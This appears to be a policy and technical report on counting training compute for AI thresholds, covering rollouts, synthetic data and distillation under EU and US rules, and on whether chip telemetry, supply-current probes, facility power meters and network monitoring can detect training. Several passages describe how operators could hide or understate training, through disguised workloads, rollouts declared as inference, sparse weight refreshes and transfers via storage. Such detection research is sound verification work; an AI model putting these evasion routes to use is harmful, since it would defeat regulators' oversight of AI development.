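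Because the statute names reinforcement learning, a developer would find it hard to argue that rollouts fall outside the count. Synthetic data for pre-training is less clear, since generating it could be considered either part of the training run or dataset preparation that happens before the run. The statute doesn't resolve this, and it has no counterpart to the Commission's instructions on discarded samples, public data or teacher models.

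New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This avoids the question of how many of the teacher's FLOP to count toward the student, because the student's coverage follows from the teacher's. The clause may not describe the final Act, since amendments later agreed with the governor brought it much closer to California's.

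President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a federal threshold in October 2023, requiring developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It did not define which operations counted, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. As Erben and colleagues note, the order also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, and applying that rule did not require judging what the chips were doing.

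### A test based on the model's state

In a study for the Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position, Erben and colleagues propose counting computation by default if it contributes directly to parameter updates. In doubtful cases, they would count it if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state.

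Self-play clearly counts. AlphaGo Zero's search positions came from the then-current version of its network, and Erben and colleagues argue that these positions would be much less useful for training a different model. Their guidance also includes reinforcement learning loops in which the model's outputs determine its next training data. Rollouts used for training therefore count.

Rollouts that never reach the trainer probably don't count under the study's annex, which excludes computation whose outputs never become inputs to a gradient calculation for the deployed model. The Commission's guidelines do count them. Consider the coding run in which the generator discarded 60% of its attempts, and assume the attempts were of equal length. For each token that reached the trainer, the update took 6N operations, generating that token took 2N, and generating the discarded ones took another 3N.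 The total is 11N under the Commission's guidelines and 8N under the study's annex. If the developer kept only one token in ten, the totals would be 26N and 8N.

The study lists soft labels among the things to count, though they fit its second question badly. A frozen teacher reading an existing text produces the same probabilities whatever state the student is in, so a developer could store them and use them to train another student with the same vocabulary. The question fits better when the teacher scores text that the student has just written, because that text depends on the student's current weights. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation needs separate treatment and list it as an open challenge.

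The study departs from the law on reusable synthetic text. Erben and colleagues would exclude both the training of the model that writes it and the forward passes that generate it. They reason that such text keeps its value after the training run, that a developer can store it and use it for other models, and that generating it resembles building any other dataset. They concede that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation, which weighs against their view.

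| Computation | Commission's guidelines ($10^{25}$ threshold) | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that reach the trainer | Count | Count |
| Rollouts discarded before training | Count | Don't count |
| Reference model's pass over the answers | Counts, by the general rule | Counts |
| Teacher's soft labels | Count, by the general rule | Count |
| Private synthetic text | Counts, with discarded samples | Doesn't count |
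| Published synthetic text | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a frozen teacher | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

### The 20% rule

Erben and colleagues would also spare providers from tracking small items in detail. If a set of techniques together uses less than 20% of total training compute, the provider could certify that, unless the regulator asked for more. They base the 20% on measurement error. The two estimating methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so their geometric mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18, which they round up to 20%.

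Most disclosed reinforcement learning would be exempt under this rule. R1-Zero's run is far below the threshold. The study cites an outside estimate that about 20% of R1's compute budget went to post-training, but the share is about 5% based on DeepSeek's own GPU-hours.

The exemption could matter for a model close to a threshold. If a provider counts $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and leaves out another $2 \times 10^{24}$, the omitted part is 18% of the total and the model is above $10^{25}$. Under the study's cross-check, providers would report both a chip-based and a parameter-based estimate, and a wide gap would prompt questions. This would probably not expose the omission. When a model trains once on everything it generates, leaving out the generation compute lowers the total for that phase only from 8N to 6N, a ratio of 1.33, and the two estimates usually differ by more than that.

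### A worked case: preference tuning Tülu 405B

Erben and colleagues use Tülu 405B as an example, an open model whose developers published their training method. The developers used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt.

They first collected prompts and generated answers with a pool of other models and the reference model, which was the version of Tülu from before this stage. A capable outside model then graded the answers, and the developers paired better ones with worse ones. They ran the reference model on the chosen pairs and recorded the probability it gave each token. Finally, they ran the model in training on the same pairs, compared its probabilities with the recorded ones, and updated its weights.

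The study sorts the products of these steps by whether anyone else could use them. Prompts, answers, grades and finished pairs could train other models, so the computation behind them doesn't count. The reference model's recorded probabilities are useful only for training this model, so that forward pass does count, although it could have happened long before the training. The total given earlier for this stage is the reference model's 2N plus the trainer's 6N, multiplied by the number of tokens:

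$$(2 + 6) \times 1.5 \times 10^{8} \times 4.05 \times 10^{11} \approx 5 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is roughly 0.001% of the FLOP behind the original model, so the 20% rule would exempt it.

The answers that the reference model wrote are hard to classify. They came from the model in training, as it was when the stage began, so the answer to the second question seems to be yes. The study nevertheless groups them with the reusable data because other developers could train on them. The same doubt applies to the corpus DeepSeek generated for R1 with a partly trained descendant of V3, and even to ordinary rollouts, which a developer can save and train on later. The test needs a rule for text that both depends on the model's state and stays useful afterwards, though reusability appears to decide the Tülu case.

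The legal result for Tülu would be the same under any definition. If the answering and grading models were all as large as Tülu and processed 100 tokens for each token it trained on, their forward passes would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.03% of the original training compute. Both assumptions are guesses that probably overstate the total.

The model's average benchmark score rose from 58.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 61.2 after preference tuning. Erben and colleagues call the gain marginal but warn that such methods can improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for systemic risk, while adding almost no FLOP. They would therefore let a regulator ask for the details of a technique even when it falls below 20%.

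### Should a threshold include this computation?

The case for counting everything is strongest where techniques are changing. Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition rewards developers for designs that satisfy its wording but not its purpose. If a rule counted only weight updates, a developer could generate a hundred answers and train only on the best, and most of the computation would go uncounted. Counting the generator's forward passes removes that incentive. It also keeps the total closer to what the developer spent, which matters if the threshold is meant to identify the companies with the most resources.

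Opponents object that this leads to double counting. DeepSeek trained V3's base model and six smaller student models on the same corpus. Generating the retained samples took about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which would be counted seven times if each model's total included it. Counting it seven times would be an error in a national tally of computing. The objection is weaker for a threshold on individual models, because the threshold is meant to measure how much computation went into each model, and a pre-training run likewise counts towards every model built on it.

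Tracing the computation is harder. A dataset may contain text from many models, and the text doesn't reliably show which model wrote it. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Even when the source is known, the compute depends on how many candidates the developer generated for each example, which could be ten or a hundred. A company preparing a pre-training collection may also take small portions of many generated datasets, and would have to decide how much of each dataset's compute to count. The Commission's exemption for public data removes part of this burden, but a buyer of private data would still need the seller's records.

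Counting synthetic data also raises a question of fairness between data sources. Text written by people adds no FLOP to the count, however expensive it was. Erben and colleagues don't want the rules to distinguish between a company that generates synthetic data itself and one that buys it.

The most fundamental objection is that FLOP spent outside pre-training may not indicate ability in the same way. Thresholds rely on a correlation between training compute and ability, and the evidence for it comes mostly from pre-training. Erben and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-weight model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, with about 2% as much compute as its original training. Merging two separately trained models, by contrast, can add their compute together without a proportional gain in ability. A FLOP spent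 on a generator's discarded attempt may add more or less ability than one spent on pre-training, and nobody can reliably convert between the two.

This objection applies equally to excluding the computation, since leaving it out assigns it a value of zero. Zero is plainly wrong for rollouts, because the developer ran them to improve the model. Whether to count the computation behind a large reusable corpus depends more on whether a regulator can get honest records of the corpus's origin. On balance, the Commission's wider count seems the better rule because it is less likely to miss a growing part of development, though some providers won't have the information it requires.

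At present, few models fall above or below a legal threshold depending on whether generation counts. Beam's pre-training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If all 100 million of its rollouts reached the trainer, Beam would cross the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP at an average of about 360,000 tokens per rollout if generation counts as well as the updates, or about 480,000 if only the updates count. The two definitions give different results only between those lengths, which are both far above any likely average. The largest models exceed the EU's threshold on pre-training alone, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to $10^{26}$ because it covers too many models. The choice of definition would matter more if developers moved towards AlphaGo Zero's ratio of generation to training compute, or if they trained many small models on the output of much larger ones.

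### What an inspector would have to know

When a model attempts 500 coding tasks, whether the forward passes count under the Commission's guidelines depends on how the developer uses the results. The passes don't count if the developer is evaluating a finished model, but they do if the scores are used for training. If the developer runs an evaluation and decides a month later to train on the successful transcripts, the passes seem to start counting then.

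To apply recital 111, the inspector would need to know whether someone intended the computation to make a model more capable. The Commission's instructions on synthetic data also depend on what happened to the batch later, such as whether any of it went into training and whether the developer published it. Under the Joint Research Centre study's test, the inspector would need to know whether the text depended on the current state of the model being trained, which means knowing which weights produced the text and which weights it was then used to change.

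Someone with a developer's records could answer all of these questions. Chips can measure how busy they are and how much power they draw, but not the purpose of a forward pass, its later use or its dependence on a model's state.

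## What do chip counters and power meters show during rollouts?

Instruments can identify the trainer in a reinforcement learning pipeline, but on present evidence they would record the generator as ordinary inference. In 2026 researchers published several detectors that distinguish training from other work using a chip's counters, the current flowing into it, or a whole building's power draw. The headline detection rates are all above 95%. None of the researchers tested reinforcement learning, and those who tested token generation classified it as inference.

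### How training differs from inference at the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the extra arithmetic of the backward pass as a physical limit, so training on a given number of tokens must use about three times as much energy as only running the model over them. This holds for existing text but may not hold for text that a chip has to generate. With the utilisation figures assumed earlier, generating a token takes more than twice as much chip time as training on it, so generation would use less energy only if a decoding chip drew less than three-eighths of a training chip's power. In any case, a power meter measures energy per second, not the number of tokens the chip handled.

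Chips look busy on Nvidia's standard utilisation counter whether they are training a model or generating rollouts. The counter records the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so it can read close to 100% while decoding uses a twentieth of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A steady high reading is more useful for telling AI work from an idle chip than for telling training from generation.

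A more useful measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. It is high in training and low in decoding. But when Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an Nvidia H100, 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the training range. Prompt processing came very close to training, while decoding stayed limited by memory. A reference model scoring finished answers, or a teacher computing soft labels for existing text, should therefore be closer to training on this measure than the generator is.

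Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and found that the optimizer step was the most recognisable part of training. During this step, the current shows a short, deep dip below its level in the forward and backward passes. They expect this is because memory speed limits the step.

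In large training runs, thousands of chips compute at high power, then pause together while the network combines their gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55 to 80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the pause. Because the chips pause at the same time, the drop can show on the building's meter. The drop is far smaller when one chip runs alone, because it has no other chips to wait for. On a single A100, an older Nvidia model, the cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

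The table applies these traits to the parts of a training pipeline. It follows from how each part computes and does not report measurements.

| Trait | Trainer | Generator writing tokens | Model reading finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Yes | No | No |
| Optimizer step, with its dip in current | Yes | No | No |
| Pause to combine gradients | Yes | No | No |
| Many operations per byte fetched | Yes | No | Yes |
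| High reading on the utilisation counter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari asked whether the counters built into recent Nvidia chips are enough to detect training. They used nine counters, which measure how busy the chip and its memory are, memory use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the job, and the readings contain nothing about the model's weights or data.

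Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. They split the recordings into short windows and computed 166 features for each, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote, then labelled each window as training or something else. It labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly and mislabelled about 3% of the non-training windows as training. Accuracy stayed above 99% when they withheld all data from one GPU model and then tested the classifier on that model.

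The runs fell into three groups:

- **Training, 867 runs.** These were 180 of ordinary supervised training, 224 of training spread over several GPUs, 42 of LoRA (fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights) and 421 of training disguised as something else.
- **Inference, 352 runs.** Language models accounted for 264 of these, and the rest were mostly image and speech models.
- **Other work, 185 runs.** This group included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

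No group contains reinforcement learning, rollouts, synthetic data generation or distillation, nor does the catalogue of disguised jobs. Rahman and Tajdari also leave them out of their list of limitations, which includes other gaps such as serving many users at once, clusters of more than eight GPUs, and chips from makers other than Nvidia.

The language-model inference group, which includes DeepSeek-V3 and R1, is therefore the closest match to a generator. DeepSeek generated its training text with models of that family. A classifier trained to label such a model's forward passes as inference would presumably still do so when the text is going into a training set.

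The classifier's design makes this outcome likely. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy, one random forest uses features such as power and memory footprint to decide whether a job is AI work, and it would easily classify a generator as AI work. A second random forest then labels the job as training or inference from the shape and rhythm of the signals, without their absolute levels. It has no third label, and a chip that never computes a gradient resembles the examples of training only in that it runs a neural network.

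### The current into a single GPU

On-chip counters are only as trustworthy as the software that reports them, which the chip's operator controls. An inspector could instead use their own probe outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work this way, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads, and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen. But their inference recordings contain only forward passes over existing text, so the 97% figure does not cover chips that are generating tokens.

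In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The recordings covered a small transformer (168 million parameters) during decoding, prompt reading, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, as well as idling and non-AI work. As a side test, Kimpson followed Gargiulo and Kulp's recipe to train classifiers on their published recordings, then applied the classifiers to the new ones. The classifiers labelled none of the decoding windows as training. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a generator, and it supports the expectation that a generator would not be classified as training.

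Kimpson's main experiment instead followed an idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier records the signals of permitted work on the operator's own chips and later looks for departures from them. Here the permitted work was decoding, reading prompts and idling. The detector, an isolation forest, scores each five-second window by how easily random cuts through the data separate it from the recorded examples. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with separate recordings of permitted work and gave the detector no examples of training workloads.

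The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, compared with 0.6% of decoding windows and 0.1% of idle ones on a separate test day. When it ran continuously and raised an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked unfamiliar, it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so the monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran non-AI programs.

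Kimpson's training runs contained no reinforcement learning, and decoding was on the permitted list. If an operator declares that a chip is serving customers but uses it to generate rollouts with the same engine and model, the current could match the recorded signature closely enough to pass. It might not, because permitted and other work scored close together on the detector's scale, with permitted work between 0.39 and 0.68 and training and non-AI work between 0.66 and 0.71. In a separate check, detectors fitted to only about four minutes of decoding from one day flagged 29% of decoding from other days. Rollouts with unusual batch sizes or answer lengths could therefore raise an alarm, but the alarm would not show that their output was going to a trainer.

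An operator could instead declare the rollouts, and the verifier could record them as permitted work. The check would then confirm that the chip was doing what the operator said. Whether the work counted as training would depend on the declaration, because the chip would draw the same current either way.

### The power of a whole building

Inspectors may not be able to put a probe on every chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a single meter on the power supply of a whole facility. Their detector looks for the once-a-second cycle of computing and combining gradients. The cycle's timing varies because one slow chip delays all the others and equipment degrades over hours, so a test for power at one fixed frequency loses the signal.

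Their solution is to follow it. The software divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each, and measures the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). It then searches for the best path through the frames:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,\,j} \;-\; \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

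Here $N$ is the number of frames and $k_j$ is the frequency chosen in frame $j$. $L$ is the logarithm of how far that frequency stands above the typical level in its frame, and $\lambda$, set to 1, is the penalty for each step the path moves between frames. A real training rhythm scores high because it produces a bright, slowly bending line, while random fluctuations score low because no smooth path follows their peaks.

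In the tests, one large job used 90% of the facility's AI power while smaller training and fine-tuning runs ran in the background. The detector's task was to classify the large job as training or inference. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught every undisguised training run when the rhythm's frequency varied by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them at 1.5 Hz, the largest variation tested. A fixed-frequency test caught 98% when the frequency didn't vary, but only 23% when it varied by 0.4 Hz. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

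All of the power data was simulated, because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. The training load follows an earlier model that grid researchers built from published measurements and that broadly matches the shape of public power traces. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference load model themselves and did not check it against measurements. They modelled decoding as random noise, assuming that it has no regular rhythm because servers constantly add and remove requests. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the simulation could not have shown a generator with a regular rhythm. Each detection rate came from 200 simulated recordings of each type, so the 1% false-alarm setting depended on the two highest-scoring inference recordings, and a real facility would need its own calibration.

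Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate reinforcement learning or a small trainer running beside a large generator, and they limit their claims to synchronous training within the frequency range they searched. At Beam's configured capacity, the trainer had about 18% of the GPUs. If its power fell by 30% at each pause, and all the chips drew similar power, the facility's total would fall by only about 5%. A longer recording might still detect that drop, but the published rates are for a training run that draws most of the measured power.

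When workloads were deliberately disguised, the on-chip classifier caught only 43 to 87% of the hardest unfamiliar cases. In the facility simulation, the strongest disguise went undetected in 13% of day-long runs. Kimpson's supply-current check still flagged at least 99.9% of windows, but nobody had tuned the disguises against it.

### Loads that imitate training

A facility meter detects a schedule, which work other than training can also follow. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that involve no training and scored them with three decision rules, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary inference. They also simulated two harder cases of real training.

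| Simulated load | Trains a model? | Share labelled as training |
|---|---|---|
| Power-management cycle in the chips | No | 100% |
| Inference requests arriving in regular bursts | No | 100% |
| Repetitive non-AI program | No | 100% |
| Gradients computed without a weight update | No | 97–100% |
| Full training steps whose updates the program discards | No | 100% |
| Training beside unrelated work of equal power | Yes | 100% |
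| Training with irregular timing | Yes | 47–100% |

In measurements of an A100, the chip's power controller produced a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large facility because the controllers of separate chips do not act in step. Their combined fluctuation grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, while the fluctuation from synchronised training grows in proportion to the number of chips. Across 10,000 chips, the controller signal would be about a hundred times smaller relative to the training signal than on a single chip.

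Regular bursts of inference don't fade in the same way if many chips work in step. Kimpson and colleagues give two ordinary examples: a pool of servers that only reads prompts under sustained load, and offline batch jobs such as bulk evaluation. Forward-only work in a training pipeline can take a similar form. A teacher computing soft labels for equal batches of stored text repeats the same computation, and if its chips ran in step, its work might be mistaken for training in facility meter readings. A generator's engines are less likely to produce a common rhythm because they finish answers of different lengths at different times. The simulations include neither case.

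### Could a meter see the switch between generating and updating?

When the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and updating the model, the pipeline has a second, much slower rhythm. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run completed a round about every 18 minutes, or about 0.0009 Hz. That is more than 300 times lower than the lowest frequency Kimpson and colleagues searched, and a five-minute recording covers only about a quarter of a round. Their software also rescales each frame by its own typical level so that slow changes in power cannot be mistaken for a training rhythm, which removes the kind of change that would show the two phases alternating.

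A detector built for this purpose could use longer recordings. A day holds about 79 rounds of that length, which might be enough to find a repeating pattern if power differs between the phases. The pattern would drift, however, because R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. Customer demand and batch jobs also change a facility's load over minutes and hours. None of these researchers has tested such a detector.

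The updates may be hard to see at the facility meter too. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 5,000 tokens, each of its 16 updates per round covered about 2.6 million tokens. On 512 chips, an update would have taken about three seconds at 40% utilisation or six seconds at 20%, so the intervals between updates would have been at or below the bottom of the searched range. All 16 updates would have taken about 45 to 90 seconds of an 18-minute round. These estimates are rough because DeepSeek didn't publish the length of each phase.

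A probe on the chip is more promising. Kimpson's test day included 188 scored episodes, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in which training alternated with permitted inference on the same GPU. The monitor detected all of them, typically three seconds after the first training step. An update phase of 45 to 90 seconds falls within that range. For a chip that alternates between the two, a classifier would probably label most of the round as inference and a short part as training. This prediction is based on one small model on one GPU, and the training was ordinary fine-tuning.

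Asynchronous systems use separate pools of chips for generating and training. "Asynchronous" here means that the generator doesn't wait for the trainer, whereas in the simulations above it describes a training run with irregular step timing. Both pools work at once, which removes most of the slow rhythm of long generating and updating phases from the facility's power. The trainer's chips still combine gradients at every step, so their own rhythm remains, and splitting the pools may make the trainer easier to find on those chips. The generator's chips never switch to training, and they pause only briefly to load new weights, which the next section discusses.

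### Finding a run without measuring it

These results imply that a detector could correctly identify every trainer and still label every generator as inference, so it would reveal that a training run existed but understate its size. None of the researchers tested this. It is a deduction from what each part of the pipeline computes and from the labels in the experiments.

The size of the error depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. In Beam's reinforcement learning, a perfect detector would attribute only 16 to 20% of the GPUs to training, or 1.1 to 1.4 million of up to 7.1 million GPU-hours. The error in FLOP is smaller if the model trains once on everything it generates, but it grows as the developer discards more of that output.

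The rule being enforced determines what chip counters and power meters need to show. For a ban on all training at a site, they only need to detect training reliably. An inspector who finds chips updating a model's weights can then ask what the neighbouring chips are doing. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets its limits in FLOP, so enforcing it also requires a total of the FLOP used. With synthetic data and distillation, there may be no weight updates at the site to detect, because they can happen months later in another building.

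A power meter cannot easily supply the missing total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy that an A100 used per operation. For 16-bit arithmetic it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied, so the same energy reading could correspond to one amount of computation or twice as much. After also allowing for other number formats and changes in idle power, the paper found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in its declared format over the same period. The figure falls to 0.059 under the paper's strictest conditions, which include the verifier being able to re-run the declared work at the chip's observed settings.

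Those measurements used matrix multiplications whose speed was limited by arithmetic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect the energy spent on moving data to vary much more when memory limits speed, as it does in decoding. Estimating a generator's FLOP from its energy use would therefore probably be less reliable than their A100 figures suggest.

Their bound also concerns work that an operator hides, but a developer can run rollouts openly and accurately describe them as inference. A verifier could then count the operations exactly and still have no basis for adding them to a model's training compute.

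## Can the path from generated tokens to a weight update be observed?

An outsider monitoring a generator's network links could often recognise reinforcement learning, because the trainer keeps sending it new weights. Synthetic data and text distillation would be much harder to recognise, because the generator is a frozen model that needs no new weights and outputs only text.

The chips look the same whatever happens to their output, so a monitor has to rely on the data that enters and leaves them. This can include new weights, generated tokens and their probabilities, and rewards. If the operator encrypts the traffic, a monitor can still record the size, direction and timing of each transfer.

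### How much data each trace contains

In the coding run where the generator discarded 60% of its attempts, far more data flowed into the generator than out of it. Chen and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion weights, using 64 GPUs for the trainer and 192 for the generator. They divided the generator's GPUs into 24 engines, each with its own copy of the weights stored at one byte per weight, so a full refresh sends 235 GB to each engine.

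For each update, the trainer receives 512 attempts of at most about 32,000 tokens each, or no more than 67 MB at four bytes per token. The tokens' probabilities could double that, and the 512 rewards add about 2 kB. In a refresh, a single engine therefore receives at least 1,750 times as much data as all 24 engines together send back.

An engine serving customers normally loads its weights once and then exchanges only prompts and replies. Repeated incoming transfers the size of the whole model would stand out against that pattern. (A later section considers ordinary services that also update their weights.)

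The table scales the same arithmetic up to a model with a trillion weights that generates a trillion tokens. The reduced sizes depend on techniques discussed below.

| Trace | Full size | Reduced size | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 TB | 2 TB | Use 17 bits per token |
| One weight refresh, per engine | 1 TB | 3.3 GB | Send only the weights that changed |
| 10,000 refreshes, per engine | 10 PB | 33 TB | Same |
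| Probability of each chosen token | 4 TB | None | Recompute it on the trainer |
| Soft labels | 200 PB | 120 TB | Keep the 20 likeliest tokens at each position |
| Rewards for 100 million rollouts | 400 MB | 12.5 MB | Send one bit for pass or fail |

### New weights arriving

Weight transfers slow down reinforcement learning, so engineers have looked for ways to shrink them. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's weights before and after each refresh in five kinds of reinforcement learning. Only 0.6 to 0.7% of the weights changed in the common 16-bit format that the generator used.

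The trainer had adjusted nearly all the weights. It keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, and most adjustments are too small to change the rounded 16-bit copy. A 16-bit weight near 0.6, for example, can change only in steps of about 0.004, so an adjustment of 0.0001 is usually lost in rounding.

Hu and colleagues' system sends the positions and new values of the changed weights, and each engine writes them into its existing copy. The engine ends up with exactly the same weights as after a full refresh, and a 500-step training run earned virtually the same average reward with either method. For a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, they project that this would cut a refresh from 1,342 GB to about 31 GB. Compressing the update further would roughly halve that.

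The savings are larger when the generator uses one byte per weight. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, only 0.0655% of the one-byte weights changed. The table's 3.3 GB is a rough estimate because it assumes the same rate in a much larger model, with four bytes for each position and one for each value.

At that rate, a refresh in the Qwen3-235B run would shrink from 235 GB to about 770 MB per engine. That is still over ten times the size of the returning tokens, but a monitor would have to recognise it mainly by its regular timing. Training only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, can similarly reduce the transfer, because the generator needs only their new values.

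A refresh may also interrupt generation, but often only briefly. Hu and colleagues list reported refresh times for models of about a trillion weights, including 740 seconds for the Slime and Miles systems, at most 20 seconds for a system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and about one second for their own. The comparison is rough because they took the other systems' figures from public documents. A power meter might detect a 20-second pause, though none of the experiments in the previous section tested for one.

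Developers can also refresh less often, although this makes learning less efficient. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, trained a model with eight billion weights on batches of 60, 120 and 240 rollouts. The largest batch needed a quarter as many refreshes as the smallest for the same number of rollouts. The time between updates rose from 72 to 270 seconds, while the time per rollout barely changed. But a rollout in a large batch tends to contribute less to learning, and on a measure that accounts for this, the largest batch was nearly twice as slow as the smallest.

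Their rollouts averaged 1.3 to 3.6 versions behind the trainer's weights, while Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16. A developer who accepted that much delay could refresh once every several updates, though each sparse refresh would then contain more changed weights.

### Refreshes that a monitor would miss

If the trainer and generator take turns on the same GPUs, as in R1-Zero's run, the updated weights usually move within a server, without crossing a link that an outsider could monitor. But those GPUs also compute the weight updates, which a current probe has a good chance of detecting.

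If the trainer and generator use separate chips in one cluster, the weights usually travel over the fast network between the chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using network taps to record traffic on a different network, the frontend, which carries requests and files in and out of the servers.

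Cankaya does not tap the links between chips because they carry much more data and any delay would slow the work. The arrays of numbers on those links also mean little without other records. This design would miss a weight refresh if the trainer and generator were in the same monitored group of servers.

Weight refreshes can also pass through storage. Hu and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2 model across several locations. The generating clusters rebuilt the current weights from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage. A monitor looking for a direct connection between trainer and generator would see only clusters exchanging files with a storage service.

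Full refreshes are easiest to see when the sites are far apart and have ordinary connections. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a run in which sending 62 GB of weights to the generators took an average of 14 minutes per round, or about 600 megabits per second. The paper proposes a sparse method to shorten these transfers.

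### Tokens, probabilities and rewards leaving

A trillion tokens fit on a 4 TB hard drive, and the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek collected for R1 would take up about 17 GB. Replies to customers leave the chips in the same form, so an observer can learn little about the output's purpose from its size. The output's destination may reveal more, since rollouts go to a trainer or a storage system while most replies go to people outside the company. But the operator controls the internal addresses, and text written to storage can later be used for any purpose.

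GRPO also needs the probability that the generating weights gave each token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes two ways to get it. The generator can send the probabilities with the tokens, or the trainer can recompute them from the finished text, in which case they never cross the network.

Developers who want accurate learning have no clear reason to send the probabilities rather than recompute them. In the paper's tests on a model with 1.7 billion weights, the training reward fell to about 0.4 when the generator sent the probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when the trainer recomputed them. The reward stayed near 0.93 when the generator was built to match the trainer's arithmetic exactly. A developer using either ordinary method would need to add corrections.

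Rewards are the smallest trace, and they may never pass through the generator. In coding tasks, a separate sandbox runs the model's code and produces the score. A monitor could see the generator exchanging commands and results with the sandbox, and this traffic can be heavy. In another of Chen and colleagues' runs, the number of tool calls per attempt rose from 20 to 51 during training. But a customer's coding agent produces the same kind of traffic, so it isn't distinctive.

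### Soft labels

Full soft labels are by far the largest trace. A teacher with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 probabilities at every position. At two bytes each, these take up 200 kB, which is 50,000 times as much data as the token itself. A chip that sends out 200 kB for every token it reads is clearly not answering customers in text.

Developers have good reason to avoid sending that much data anyway. If they keep only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, with four bytes to identify each one and two for its probability, the labels take up 120 bytes per token. That is still 30 times the size of the text, but a thousand-token document would need only 120 kB of labels. Running the teacher and student in the same cluster means that even the full labels never cross outside links.

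### What each pipeline leaves behind

| Pipeline | Weights sent to the generator | Data leaving the generator | Time before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | After every round or every few updates | Tokens, and often their probabilities | Usually minutes |
| Synthetic data | Once | Text | Up to months |
| Distillation from text | Once | Text | Up to months |
| Distillation from soft labels | Once | Up to 200 kB per token | Seconds if teacher and student run together |

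On-policy learning is the only pipeline in which the training process keeps sending data to the generator, so a monitor on the link between them could show that they are connected.

When a model generates synthetic data or text for distillation, its traffic would look like ordinary inference to a network monitor. Someone could then carry the finished text to the trainer on a disk, and nothing in the file would identify the model to be trained on it.

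Developers can also combine the approaches. They could freeze the weights for two days, generate a large batch of answers, train on the best ones elsewhere, and load the improved weights for another batch. The weights would then be refreshed every two days instead of every few minutes. This would require a training method that tolerates answers from older weights, which GRPO does not.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

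A treaty could make training traffic too slow to be useful instead of trying to detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Its example limit for the connections between pods is 1 megabit per second (125 kB per second) in each direction.

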